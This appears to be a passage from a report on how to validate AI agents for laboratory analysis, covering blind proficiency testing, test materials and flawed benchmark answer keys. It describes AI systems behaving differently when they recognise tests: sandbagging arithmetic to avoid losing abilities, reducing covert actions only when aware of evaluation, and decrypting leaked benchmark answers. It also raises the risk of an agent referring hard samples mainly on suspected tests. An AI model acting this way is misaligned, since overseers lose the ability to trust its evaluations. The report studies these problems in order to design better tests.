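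There is some evidence that sites using different models would still share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are hard to interpret because the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who picked every probability at random between 0 and 100% would have errors that correlate at 0.75. The correlations alone therefore don't show whether the models make the same mistakes or just face the same unpredictable events.

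*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. But suppose both models always get the easy 80% of the questions right and guess independently on the other 20%. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they now agree on 90% of the questions because they find the same questions easy.

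This is a fair reply to the claim that AI models are unusually alike, but it doesn't help a proficiency testing programme much. A peak that is hard for every model will pull the average towards the wrong answer, whatever the reason for the shared error.

A better reply is to set the target by weighing the drug. The grade then does not depend on how many sites share a model, so the objection fails for the drug study. It holds wherever agreement is the only standard, as it mostly is for the exploratory analysis. Even there, if a programme records which model each site uses, its organisers could notice that 14 sites had reported 60 and six had reported 50, and investigate. But if every site ran the same model, there would be no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

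### Inputs too rare to test

An agent may work well on ordinary inputs but fail badly on a rare one, such as a peak distorted by a leaking valve. No practical set of test samples will contain every such case. As with the 200 validation trials, an agent that makes no mistakes in n trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that an agent misreads fewer than one sample in 3,000, a laboratory would need about 9,000 trials without a mistake, three times the number of samples in the study.

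Under the draft annex, test data should reflect "all common and rare variations" within the model's intended use. ISPE replied that companies might read this as a requirement to test every possible input, which is often not feasible, and proposed "relevant common, rare, and edge case scenarios" instead. That wording is easier to comply with, but someone still has to identify the scenarios.

Chemistry has the same gap, because a laboratory can't test its method on blood from every kind of patient. Under M10, the laboratory watches for odd samples during the study, for example by monitoring the internal standard's signal. It could check the agent's input in a similar way, using a script that compares the width, shape and noise of every peak with those in the validation files and sends unusual ones to a chemist. The draft annex also requires companies to monitor whether the input data still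 fall within the range they tested. The script would miss an unusual input whose peaks match the validation files on those three features.

In the drug study, one misread sample in 3,000 would usually have little effect on the average concentrations, so a rare failure is tolerable unless it is large or affects a crucial sample. The objection is strongest for the exploratory analysis, which produces one conclusion that a single failure can ruin. Each dataset is also new, so there are no similar past inputs from which to draw test samples.

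### Code that people test and then freeze

A laboratory could get around several of these problems by using the AI only to write the analysis program. For the drug study, the agent would write a script that finds the peaks and fits the calibration line. A chemist and a programmer would read the script, and the laboratory would test it on files with known answers and lock the version. The script would then analyse all 60 runs without the agent.

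The same file would now give the same result every time, so most of the 96 validation trials that measured the agent's repeatability and intermediate precision would become unnecessary. Rare inputs would remain a problem, but the script could only apply its written steps to them.

Regulation may also be simpler for a frozen script. The draft annex covers models that gained their abilities by training on data, "rather than being explicitly programmed". A frozen script would appear to fall outside it, even if an AI wrote the code, and to come under the ordinary European rules for computerised systems. The draft doesn't mention code written by AI, so this is an interpretation. Canada's Drug Agency takes a related position on evidence from patient records and similar data. According to Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE*, the agency's guidance is that explainable methods without AI should remain the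 primary approach where they can give robust results.

Freezing the code makes a pipeline less flexible. In the spectral analysis study described earlier, an agent succeeded on most of the spectra on which a fixed script had failed. With a frozen script alone, a person would have to handle all of those. That is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for the drug study, whose peaks are much alike. In the exploratory analysis, the agent would write new code for each question and use it once. Freezing that code would let others rerun the analysis, but it wouldn't show that the agent had chosen a sensible one.

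### A person who checks each result

Regulators already expect human review in many settings. BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* reports that Purolea Cosmetics Lab received the April letter, and that the FDA's position is that qualified quality staff must review AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance. James Boiani, a lawyer who specialises in FDA regulation, told BioSpace that he considers the letter a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved.

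The draft annex allows a company to test a model less if a person makes the decision, but the company must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

Bhandari describes a case in which having staff review each output wasn't enough. A European drug company had built a tool that read reports of incidents in its factories and proposed a risk rating for each. Quality staff approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings by site, they found that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. The model had been trained on reports from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked the words that the model associated with serious incidents, so the model rated some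 high-risk incidents as low or medium.

A similar thing could happen in the drug study. A chemist who reads only the agent's table of concentrations can't see the peak mistake. If she sees each peak with its edges drawn, she might notice the small bump, or she might accept it 3,000 times. She would have a better chance of catching the mistake with a Bland–Altman plot comparing the agent's results with those of a conventional script. ISPE also argues against checking every output, and prefers automated monitoring that refers anomalies to experts. That saves labour, but it finds only the kinds of anomaly it has been programmed to look for.

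Human review matters more in the exploratory analysis, where an experienced statistician can question the reasoning. To do that, she needs the agent's complete log as well as its conclusion. If nothing in the data explains the dizziness and the agent makes 300 comparisons at a 5% threshold, it will find about 15 apparent explanations by chance. A reviewer who sees only the best one can't tell that it came from 300 attempts.

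### Qualifying the AI as laboratories qualify staff

Laboratories assess their analysts differently from how they validate methods. Under CLIA, supervisors assess the competence of staff who run the more demanding tests, twice in each person's first year and annually after that. Supervisors watch staff work, review their records and quality control results, have them test samples that are blind or already analysed, and assess their problem-solving. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* lists competency assessment among the laboratory systems that healthcare could adapt for AI, but doesn't describe how. FDA's device centre raised a similar idea in its August discussion paper on generative AI.

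This model suits work without a fixed procedure. A laboratory lets a qualified chemist deal with a kind of peak she has never seen because her training and record suggest she will handle it sensibly or ask for help.

That inference is less safe for an AI. Someone who can rank a series of samples correctly can usually also count what is in them, but the agent in *BIABench* got the order right and the counts badly wrong. Passing an assessment on hard tasks may therefore be weak evidence that an AI can do easier ones that the assessment left out. The maker of a hosted model can also replace it between two assessments. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so unlike a group of chemists, they can't usefully check one another.

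For the drug study, staff-style qualification would be a poor substitute for known-answer samples, which test the task itself in every run. For the exploratory analysis it may be the best of the three alternatives, because companies already trust human statisticians on the basis of their training and record, and may ask a second one to analyse the data independently when the question is important. The company could give the dizziness question to the agent and, separately, to a person or a different model. If the two gave different explanations, the company would know that the answer depended on choices made during the analysis, but not which explanation was right.

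## Do people and AI models work differently when they know it is a test?

Most of the checks described so far assume that whoever takes a test works the same way during it as on an ordinary day. CLIA requires laboratories to handle PT samples like patients' specimens, but the staff can see which vials came from the programme. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured the effect of that knowledge by sending laboratories some samples openly and others disguised as routine work.

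### Urine and blood in disguise

LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977), in *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, added drugs to urine so that it resembled specimens from people with addictions. Hospital administrators and officials of methadone centres, which treat opioid addiction, sent the samples to their usual laboratories as if they came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as part of the regular proficiency testing programme of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). According to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the laboratories missed drugs more often in the disguised samples and more often reported drugs that weren't there. The contents of the samples can't explain the difference, because they were identical,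 but the disguised samples travelled by a different route.

CDC ran further blind surveys over the next few years. Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, concluded that good results on mailed tests don't necessarily mean good work on patients' specimens. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, tested 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics and concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Error rates varied widely between laboratories and reached 100% for some drugs, meaning that at least one laboratory missed the drug in every disguised sample that contained it.

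Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent open and blind samples to 50 commercial laboratories that had volunteered. Some samples contained drugs at the concentrations casual use would produce, and others contained none. Results on the open samples were about as good as in existing PT programmes. The laboratories produced more "apparent false-negatives" on the blind samples, but this result is less clear than the previous study's because Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty running the blind part and comparing it with the open one. Some of the false-negatives may not be errors either, since a laboratory that calls a faint trace negative may only be applying its usual cutoff.

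*Status of Drugs-of-Abuse Testing in Urine under Blind Conditions* (Frings, Battaglia and White, 1989), a study done for the professional society now called ADLM, reported 97% accuracy and no false positives across 31 laboratories. Laboratories may well have improved between the 1985 and 1989 studies, but the studies used different laboratories and samples, so comparing their figures is weak evidence of improvement. The 1989 study does show that blind testing doesn't always expose poor work.

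The best numbers come from blood lead testing, where laboratories did worse when they did not know they were being tested. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent samples from up to 72 pools of blood to up to 42 certified laboratories, both openly as test samples and disguised as patients' specimens. They graded both sets by the CLIA limit of the time, which allowed an error of 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. Of the results for disguised samples, 17.7% were unacceptable, compared with 4.5% for open ones.

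In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples. Seven passed the open test but scored below the 80% pass mark overall on the blind samples, and two of them had discrepancies large enough to call for investigation. But Parsons and colleagues judged most of the differences clinically insignificant. For example, a lead result that is off by 5 micrograms fails the limit but may not change what a doctor does.

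That judgement is reasonable for patients but less reassuring for anyone who relies on PT grades. If every sample had the same independent chance of failing, a laboratory that had to pass four of five samples would fail an event about 2% of the time at the open rate and about 22% of the time at the blind rate. The true figures would differ because errors cluster in particular laboratories, but a modest change in care can have a large effect on who passes.

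### How extra care changes a number

The simplest way to do better on a known test is to measure the sample more than once and report the average. If a single measurement has a standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of:

σ / √n

Measuring each known test sample twice could explain most of the gap between the blind and open failure rates for blood lead, though the study doesn't establish that laboratories did this. If all the blind errors were random scatter, a failure rate of 17.7% would put the acceptance limit 1.35 standard deviations from the target. Averaging two measurements of each sample would put the limit 1.35 × √2 = 1.91 standard deviations away, and only 5.6% of results would fail. With three measurements, 1.9% would fail. The open failure rate was 4.5%, which is between these two rates.

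Averaging repeated measurements doesn't correct an instrument that always reads 10% high, but other kinds of care do help. In *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a laboratory told in advance which substance to look for can clean and optimise its instruments, prepare fresh standards and give its glassware special attention. In their own test, run by the FDA, they withheld the name of the substance. Fourteen veterinary laboratories received a description of calves that had died after seizures, an image of brain tissue, and samples of brain and liver, and each had to decide what to measure.

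Thirteen of the fourteen laboratories identified lead poisoning. The other had technical problems and sent the lead measurement to a subcontractor, which reported 0.24 micrograms per gram. The organisers had added 16, so the laboratory wrongly ruled lead out. All the laboratories knew this was a test and could take extra care, but they couldn't prepare for one particular substance. Tkachenko and colleagues had no ordinary proficiency test on the same samples for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

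### How Houston hides its test cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has run a blind testing programme since 2015. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, creates mock cases and submits them alongside real ones. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedure in detail.

To create a mock drink-driving case, a staff member takes a suspect's name and birth date from a website that generates fake identities, picks a Houston address from an online map and gets a real incident number from the police records system. She buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label and seals the tubes in the kit that officers use. The police property room then bar-codes the kit like any other. For sections where an officer must request the analysis, several officers let the Quality Division submit requests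 in their names. The division warns the officer about each case in case an analyst calls with a question about it.

Blind drug cases were harder to prepare because pure reference drugs didn't look like what Houston's analysts saw every day, so the centre obtained real street drugs that the police were about to destroy. For fingerprints, staff volunteers left their own prints on objects, and the local fingerprint database held their records under false names. By 2018 the centre aimed for blind cases to make up about 5% of each section's monthly work.

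Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 blind cases, and analysts completed 901 of them. In 40 of those, a firearms examiner knowingly checked a colleague's work without seeing the colleague's conclusion. The other 861 were meant to pass as real cases.

| Section | Disguised cases completed | Recognised as tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
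| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and other biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 6% |

The count includes only the cases that analysts reported as suspected tests. To encourage reporting, the centre gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each correct guess, but it fines them $1 for mistaking a real case for a test.

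Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together and ended up in one batch. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their spectra were almost identical. A firearms examiner recognised a gun from the centre's own collection, and a fingerprint analyst found prints on a crowbar where a person using it would not put their hands.

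### What the Houston cases found

All 901 completed cases were rated satisfactory. Unexpected results came from errors in preparing the samples. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to be cocaine because the Quality Division had contaminated it.

The programme found two faults in procedure. An analyst who copied text messages from a phone by hand captured only part of them, and the centre rewrote its instructions. In a drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a box ticked to request fingerprint work on the packaging, so the work wasn't done. The centre now has a third person check for the tick. An ordinary proficiency test would probably have missed the second fault, because it tests the chemistry and doesn't come in a police envelope with request boxes.

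Nearly 900 cases without an analytical error is a good record, but it depends on what the centre accepted as satisfactory. When a fingerprint analyst found no prints, the case passed as long as she had used the right sequence of techniques. The centre also makes and grades the cases itself. The toxicology record is more informative because the answers are numbers, but even with no errors in 381 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.8% at 95% confidence.

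The Houston Forensic Science Center's blind testing programme continues, with 156 blind toxicology cases submitted in 2025 (*Board of Directors Meeting*, 2026). The law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents the programme as a way to collect the performance statistics that forensic science has lacked in court.

### When a test makes people more cautious

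Knowing they were being tested made the urine and blood laboratories more accurate, but it may affect firearms examiners differently. These examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases and conclude that the same gun fired them, that different guns did, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 blind cases completed in Houston between 2015 and 2021. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion. But of the 558 determinations where the truth was known, 225 (40.3%) were inconclusive. When two items came from different guns, examiners said so only 26% of the time. The Houston centre counts an inconclusive result as acceptable if the marks were too poor to decide, and it had deliberately chosen difficult evidence.

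Some of those examiners had recognised the test. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, compared them with the examiners who had not in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), written with the Houston laboratory's head, Peter Stout, and others. The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. Undark reports that examiners who had recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to call a comparison inconclusive. That would make error rates in open studies look too low, since an examiner who calls a hard comparison inconclusive can't get it wrong.

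The finding is contested. Three of 11 examiners had recognised tests, all in one laboratory, and Stout himself warns that the results might not generalise to the roughly 900 examiners he estimates work in the country. Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told Undark that several problems prevent firm conclusions. The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation into concerns about it. The cause is also unclear, because examiners didn't recognise tests at random. Whatever made a bullet look artificial, such as being too clean, might also have made it harder or easier to compare.

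Still, the possibility matters for an AI pipeline that can decline to answer. Suppose the agent in the drug study is allowed to send doubtful peaks to a chemist. If it refers 2% of real samples but 20% of the samples it takes for tests, its test results will look excellent because the hard peaks aren't graded. A tester should therefore count referrals as well as errors, and compare the referral rates on test files and study files.

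### How often AI models identify a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement of it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public benchmarks and some from real use, and asked models to judge whether each came from a test or from real use.

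In one study, AI models and a small group of people judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their judgements were scored by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, and the people reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chat, which is a concern for laboratory pipelines that use such agents. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study and are probably at least as good at recognising tests.

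The experiment measured how well a model can tell whether it is looking at a test when asked, which doesn't show that it would raise the question unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, provides closer evidence. An automated auditor, itself an AI model, put Sonnet 4.5 through scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour, and in about 13% of the transcripts the model remarked that the situation looked like a test. This figure is probably a minimum, since a model can pick up on cues without writing about them. However, the scenarios were deliberately odd, unlike a file of mass spectrometer data, so the figure may not apply to laboratory analyses.

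An AUC of 0.83 is also less useful for spotting tests when tests are rare. In the M10 scheme for the drug study, each run has 58 unlabelled files, eight of which are QC files. If the agent scored files with that AUC, and its scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, it could flag about 75% of the QC files while also flagging 25% of the study files. It would then flag 6 QC files and 12 or 13 study files, so about two-thirds of its guesses would be wrong. If it took extra care with every flagged file, it would also do so with a quarter of the volunteers' samples.

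### Whether it changes the answer

In tests that check whether a model lies, cheats or breaks rules, recognising the test changes the result. The Sonnet 4.5 card describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. In some of these experiments, the model then misbehaved more often.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI models behave differently when they recognize a test. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned being evaluated. When the researchers manipulated how often it did so, covert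 actions fell as these mentions increased and rose as they decreased. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing the test.

Measuring a peak is different from a conduct test, where the model has a reason to act differently when observed, or at least may have learned one in training. In the drug study, the right concentration is the same whether or not anyone checks it. An agent also doesn't get tired or hurry to clear a queue at the end of a shift, and tiredness and hurry probably explain some of the carelessness in the urine studies.

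An analysis can nevertheless go differently if the result has consequences for the model. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave models arithmetic problems along with a document stating that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the problems right when high scores were desirable and 34% when it had read the warning. The model is old and the incentive was artificial, but what it had read about the test led it to give wrong answers on a task it could do almost perfectly.

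The people running a pipeline may be a greater concern than the model. The site's staff could notice that a test file has arrived, switch to a more expensive model for the day, run the analysis five times and submit the middle result. These tricks closely resemble a laboratory measuring a proficiency-testing sample twice. They would work even if the model treated every file alike, so hiding the test only from the model would not prevent them.

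### An experiment a laboratory could run

Comparing open and blind tests is easier with an AI agent than it was for LaMotte and colleagues, because people remember samples, whereas an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can analyse the same file twice without knowing it. The laboratory for the drug study could give the agent each of 200 files twice, once labelled "proficiency test" and once as part of an ordinary run.

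Testing whether an AI agent works differently when it knows it is being tested would take three passes through the same task, one labeled as a test and two disguised as ordinary work. The second disguised pass is needed to measure how much the agent's answers vary when nothing has changed. If the labeled and disguised results differ by 2% on average and the two disguised passes also differ by 2%, the label made no detectable difference.

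Counting only passes and failures would discard most of the information. Suppose the agent misses the limit on 1% of labelled files and 3% of disguised ones. In 200 pairs, the laboratory might find five where only the disguised copy failed and one where only the labelled copy did. If labelling made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still arise about 22% of the time, so the laboratory couldn't conclude much. It would learn more from the log, which shows how many tool calls the agent made per file, how often it refitted the calibration line, and how many peaks it referred to a chemist. If the agent refits the line in half of the labelled runs and a tenth of the disguised ones, it is working differently, even if the difference hasn't yet produced a wrong concentration.

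### Building blind tests from past jobs

A test file is hardest to spot when it comes from a real job that the laboratory has already finished, because it has the noise, drifting baseline and untidy names of ordinary work. The tester then alters the file so that the correct answer changes by a known amount.

On the drug study's calibration line, with its slope of 0.02, a volunteer's sample with a ratio of 1.00 contains 50 nanograms per millilitre. The tester takes the recorded drug peak of a 20-nanogram calibration standard, whose ratio is 0.40, scales it to the sample's internal standard and adds it to the sample's trace. The new ratio is:

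R′ = 1.00 + 0.40 = 1.40

The agent should now report 1.40 / 0.02 = 70, which is 20 more than before. The tester needed to know only the size of the change, not the true concentration in the original.

This convenient check can miss a mistake that affects both files equally. If the original file contains the breakdown product and the agent makes the peak mistake, it reports 60 for the original and 80 for the altered copy. The difference is the expected 20, so the tester doesn't see the mistake. To catch it, the tester can make another copy from a clean sample and add the recorded signal of the pure breakdown product beside the drug's peak. The correct answer stays at 50, so an agent that reports 60 has failed.

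Altered copies can still look like tests, and the Houston cases suggest where to look for the signs.

| What gave a Houston case away | What might give a test file away | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting too neat for an officer | A simulated trace without noise, or concentrations that are all round numbers | Alter recorded data, and choose uneven amounts |
| Consecutive case numbers in one batch | Test files with the same creation time | Copy names and times from the pattern of routine files |
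| Two analysts with identical spectra | The same file in two runs, read by agents that share a memory | Use each altered copy once |
| A gun from the laboratory's own collection | A dataset the model saw in training | Use unpublished files |
| The Quality Division's name in the evidence record | A folder called "validation", or an unusual file owner | Send the file through the queue that study files use |

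The site's staff also need to be kept from knowing which copies are altered. In Houston, only the Quality Division can see which cases in the laboratory's computer system are blind tests. An AI site could give the list of altered copies to someone who neither writes the agent's instructions nor reviews its results. That person would also need to remove the copies before anyone uses the data, so that no invented volunteer ends up in the drug study. Houston takes similar precautions. It limits its blind fingerprint cases to types of offence whose prints examiners search only in the local database, and it keeps DNA profiles from its test cases out of the national database.

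At Houston's rate of 5%, the drug study would include 150 altered copies among its 3,000 samples, which is two or three per run. The copies would be separate from the QC samples that M10 requires, which go through the chemical analysis, and would test only the agent and whoever handles its output.

Reviewers can work blind, as analysts can. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* cites a European study of firearms casework in which the odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. A chemist who can see an agent's answer while checking its concentrations is in the same position as the examiner who knew the first conclusion, and so is a second AI model that receives the first one's report. The chemist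 in the M10 scheme avoids this by reading her 200 files blind.

The testing programme itself doesn't need to be secret. Houston's analysts all know that any case might be a test, and Parsons and colleagues thought that occasional blind samples might deter laboratories from giving test samples special treatment. A site could tell the agent in its instructions that some files in every run have known answers. If the agent can't tell which ones they are, it can only respond by treating all the files the same way.

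### Recognising a test is not the same as having seen the answers

A model can do well on a test because it detects the test and works more carefully, or because it already has the answers, for example from a published dataset in its training data. People who test AI call the second problem contamination. A contaminated model may repeat a number it has seen before without detecting the test. A model that does detect the test may never have seen the data and may get its high score by doing the analysis, though with more effort than it gives to routine files.

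Contamination and test recognition need separate remedies. New files remove contamination, but a new file in a folder marked "proficiency test" is still obviously a test. Disguising a file doesn't remove contamination if the file comes from a public dataset.

Altered copies of published files can help to distinguish an agent that relies on memory or expectation from one that takes less care when it doesn't know it is being tested. Suppose a published file has a known answer of 50 and the tester changes the data so that the answer is 70. An agent that still reports 50 is probably relying on memory or on what it expects the drug to do, as agents did in some of the failures in *OmicsBench*. If it reports 70 whether the file is labelled as a test or disguised as routine work, neither problem has shown up. If it reports 70 when the file is labelled and 77 when it is disguised, it can do the analysis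 but doesn't always do it carefully.

An AI agent with internet access that suspects it is being tested can also look up the answers. Anthropic described this in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). BrowseComp is a public test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and its makers published the answers in encrypted form. Anthropic found that on nine questions Opus 4.6 came across answers that other people had leaked online. On two others, the model searched for a long time without success, guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and then found and decrypted the answers.

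The model worked out which test it was taking, though nobody had told it that it was being tested. The encrypted answers were harmless until then, so a tester who had checked only for leaked answers would have missed the danger. The precaution for the drug study is straightforward, since an agent that measures peaks doesn't need internet access, and the file of target values can be kept on a machine it can't reach.

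## Do the test samples and their answers represent real work?

Even when an analyst believes a test sample came from a patient, the result can mislead, because the test material may behave differently in the instrument. Laboratory scientists call a material commutable if it behaves like patients' samples. Miller, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment*, define the property by comparing two methods. A tester measures a panel of patients' samples by both methods, plots one set of results against the other, and calculates a band that should contain 95% of further patients' samples. The test material is commutable for those two methods if its point falls inside the band. About half of the materials in the studies that Miller and colleagues review were not commutable.

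### Vitamin D by four methods

In 2009 the College of American Pathologists sent laboratories two kinds of sample for vitamin D. One was conventional processed material and the other was human serum that had only been frozen. These are the average results, in nanograms per millilitre, from four groups of laboratories that each used similar methods:

| Method group | Processed sample (laboratories) | Fresh-frozen serum (laboratories) |
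|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119.8 (25) | 23.5 (8) |
| 2 | 97.6 (108) | 25.9 (53) |
| 3 | 51.2 (19) | 30.1 (12) |
| 4 | 55.9 (24) | 26.4 (15) |

The samples held different amounts of vitamin D, so results can be compared only within a column. Groups 2 and 4 differ by 2% on real serum, but on the processed sample group 2 reads 75% higher than group 4. A doctor could use either method, but anyone who judged them by the processed sample would conclude that at least one was badly wrong.

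Processing makes test samples less like real blood. A manufacturer may start with frozen plasma, turn it into serum by adding calcium and the clotting enzyme thrombin, dialyse and concentrate it, add proteins and preservatives, and freeze-dry it. These steps make the product stable and give it the desired concentrations.

The effect varies with the substance measured. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) describes a New York survey in which laboratories ran the same tests on liquid serum, plasma converted to serum, and a freeze-dried version of the converted plasma. For HDL cholesterol, the coefficient of variation between laboratories was 11.4% on the liquid serum, 28.7% on the converted plasma and 52.1% on the freeze-dried material. For glucose, it was 6.9% on both the liquid serum and the freeze-dried material.

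### Grading inside a method group

Suppose a programme grades the processed vitamin D sample against the average of all 176 laboratories, about 90, and allows an error of 25%. Acceptable results run from 68 to 113, so the average laboratory in each of groups 1, 3 and 4 fails. With the fresh-frozen serum, the average laboratory in every group passes under the same rule.

Programmes usually avoid such unfair failures by comparing each laboratory only with others that use the same kind of method. This checks whether a laboratory runs its method as others do, but it hides any bias the whole group shares, such as a kit maker's calibration error or, among AI sites, a mistake in a model they all use.

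Some programmes also set the acceptance limits from the spread of results within the group, often at two or three standard deviations. Group 1's results on the processed sample had a coefficient of variation of 58.2%, so limits of two standard deviations would run from below zero to 259, and a laboratory that reported no vitamin D would pass. Group 2's limits would be 75 to 120. Laboratories with an imprecise method therefore have little reason to replace it, and Rej warns that grading by method group may keep poor procedures in use.

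The better solution is to send real serum and set the target with a reference method. The Dutch programme that Miller and colleagues describe pools leftover patient serum, adds calcium or a pure enzyme to raise some concentrations, and ships the serum on dry ice. They say such programmes are rare, partly because of the cost. Incurred sample reanalysis avoids the problem by using the study's own samples, but it has no target value.

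Imperfect test samples can still identify poor laboratories. New York's inspectors collected patients' specimens that more than 200 laboratories had analysed for cholesterol or theophylline, an asthma drug, and had them remeasured by reference methods. For theophylline, all the laboratories with poor proficiency testing results also did substandard routine work, and 94% of those with good results did acceptable routine work. For cholesterol, the laboratories' average bias was 1.47% on both patients' specimens and test samples. Both substances are stable and have good reference methods, which probably makes them easier to test well than most others.

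### Test samples that are too easy

A test sample can behave like a real one and still be easier to analyse. Neuman and colleagues, who ran the blind firearms tests in Houston, cite several scholars who consider forensic proficiency tests too easy. They add that the agreed answer in an open firearms test is usually either that the same gun fired both items or that different guns did, so examiners rarely see a comparison they should judge inconclusive.

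The Houston centre included such comparisons in its blind cases by using guns that mark bullets poorly and different guns of the same type. Examiners called 61.8% of the bullet comparisons inconclusive, compared with 21.5% of the cartridge case comparisons. A test made mostly of clean cartridge cases would therefore be a poor measure of an examiner's work on bullets. The study gave the examiners no open test, so these figures don't show how much easier the open tests are.

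Grading by agreement also removes hard samples. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* (Oglesbee, Cowan and colleagues, 2017) reviewed ten years of tests in which laboratories had to identify rare inherited disorders from patients' blood or urine. The programme normally graded a sample only if more than 80% of participants agreed on the answer. All the laboratories recognised phenylketonuria, which has an obvious chemical signature. Two samples from patients with Sly syndrome, whose signature is much subtler, produced no consensus, so they were left out of the analysis and the laboratories' overall scores.

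Test samples can be harder than routine work in other ways. Rej notes that programmes often add a substance at concentrations far above those most laboratories see. But the samples seldom include the other drugs and metabolites that interfere with tests on real patients.

### When the answer key is wrong

Two audits in 2026 found that many of the answers in widely used AI test sets, or the rules for scoring them, were wrong.

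FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

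The other audit covered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that a model solves by changing code until hidden tests pass. Three engineers had checked each problem before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution and so rejected other correct ones. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

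The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were 138 of the set's 500. That is 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the total. The audit also covered only problems that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that set and found faults in about 30% of 731 tasks.

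BixBench, whose questions use real biological datasets, is closer to laboratory work. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes BixBench reference analyses that applied a statistical program to already normalised data or dropped samples without giving a rule. Phylo and several experts corrected a subset of 50 questions. Four agents that had scored 38–52% on the full set scored 61–89% on the subset, and their ranking didn't change. Phylo chose which questions to keep and sells the agent that came first, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

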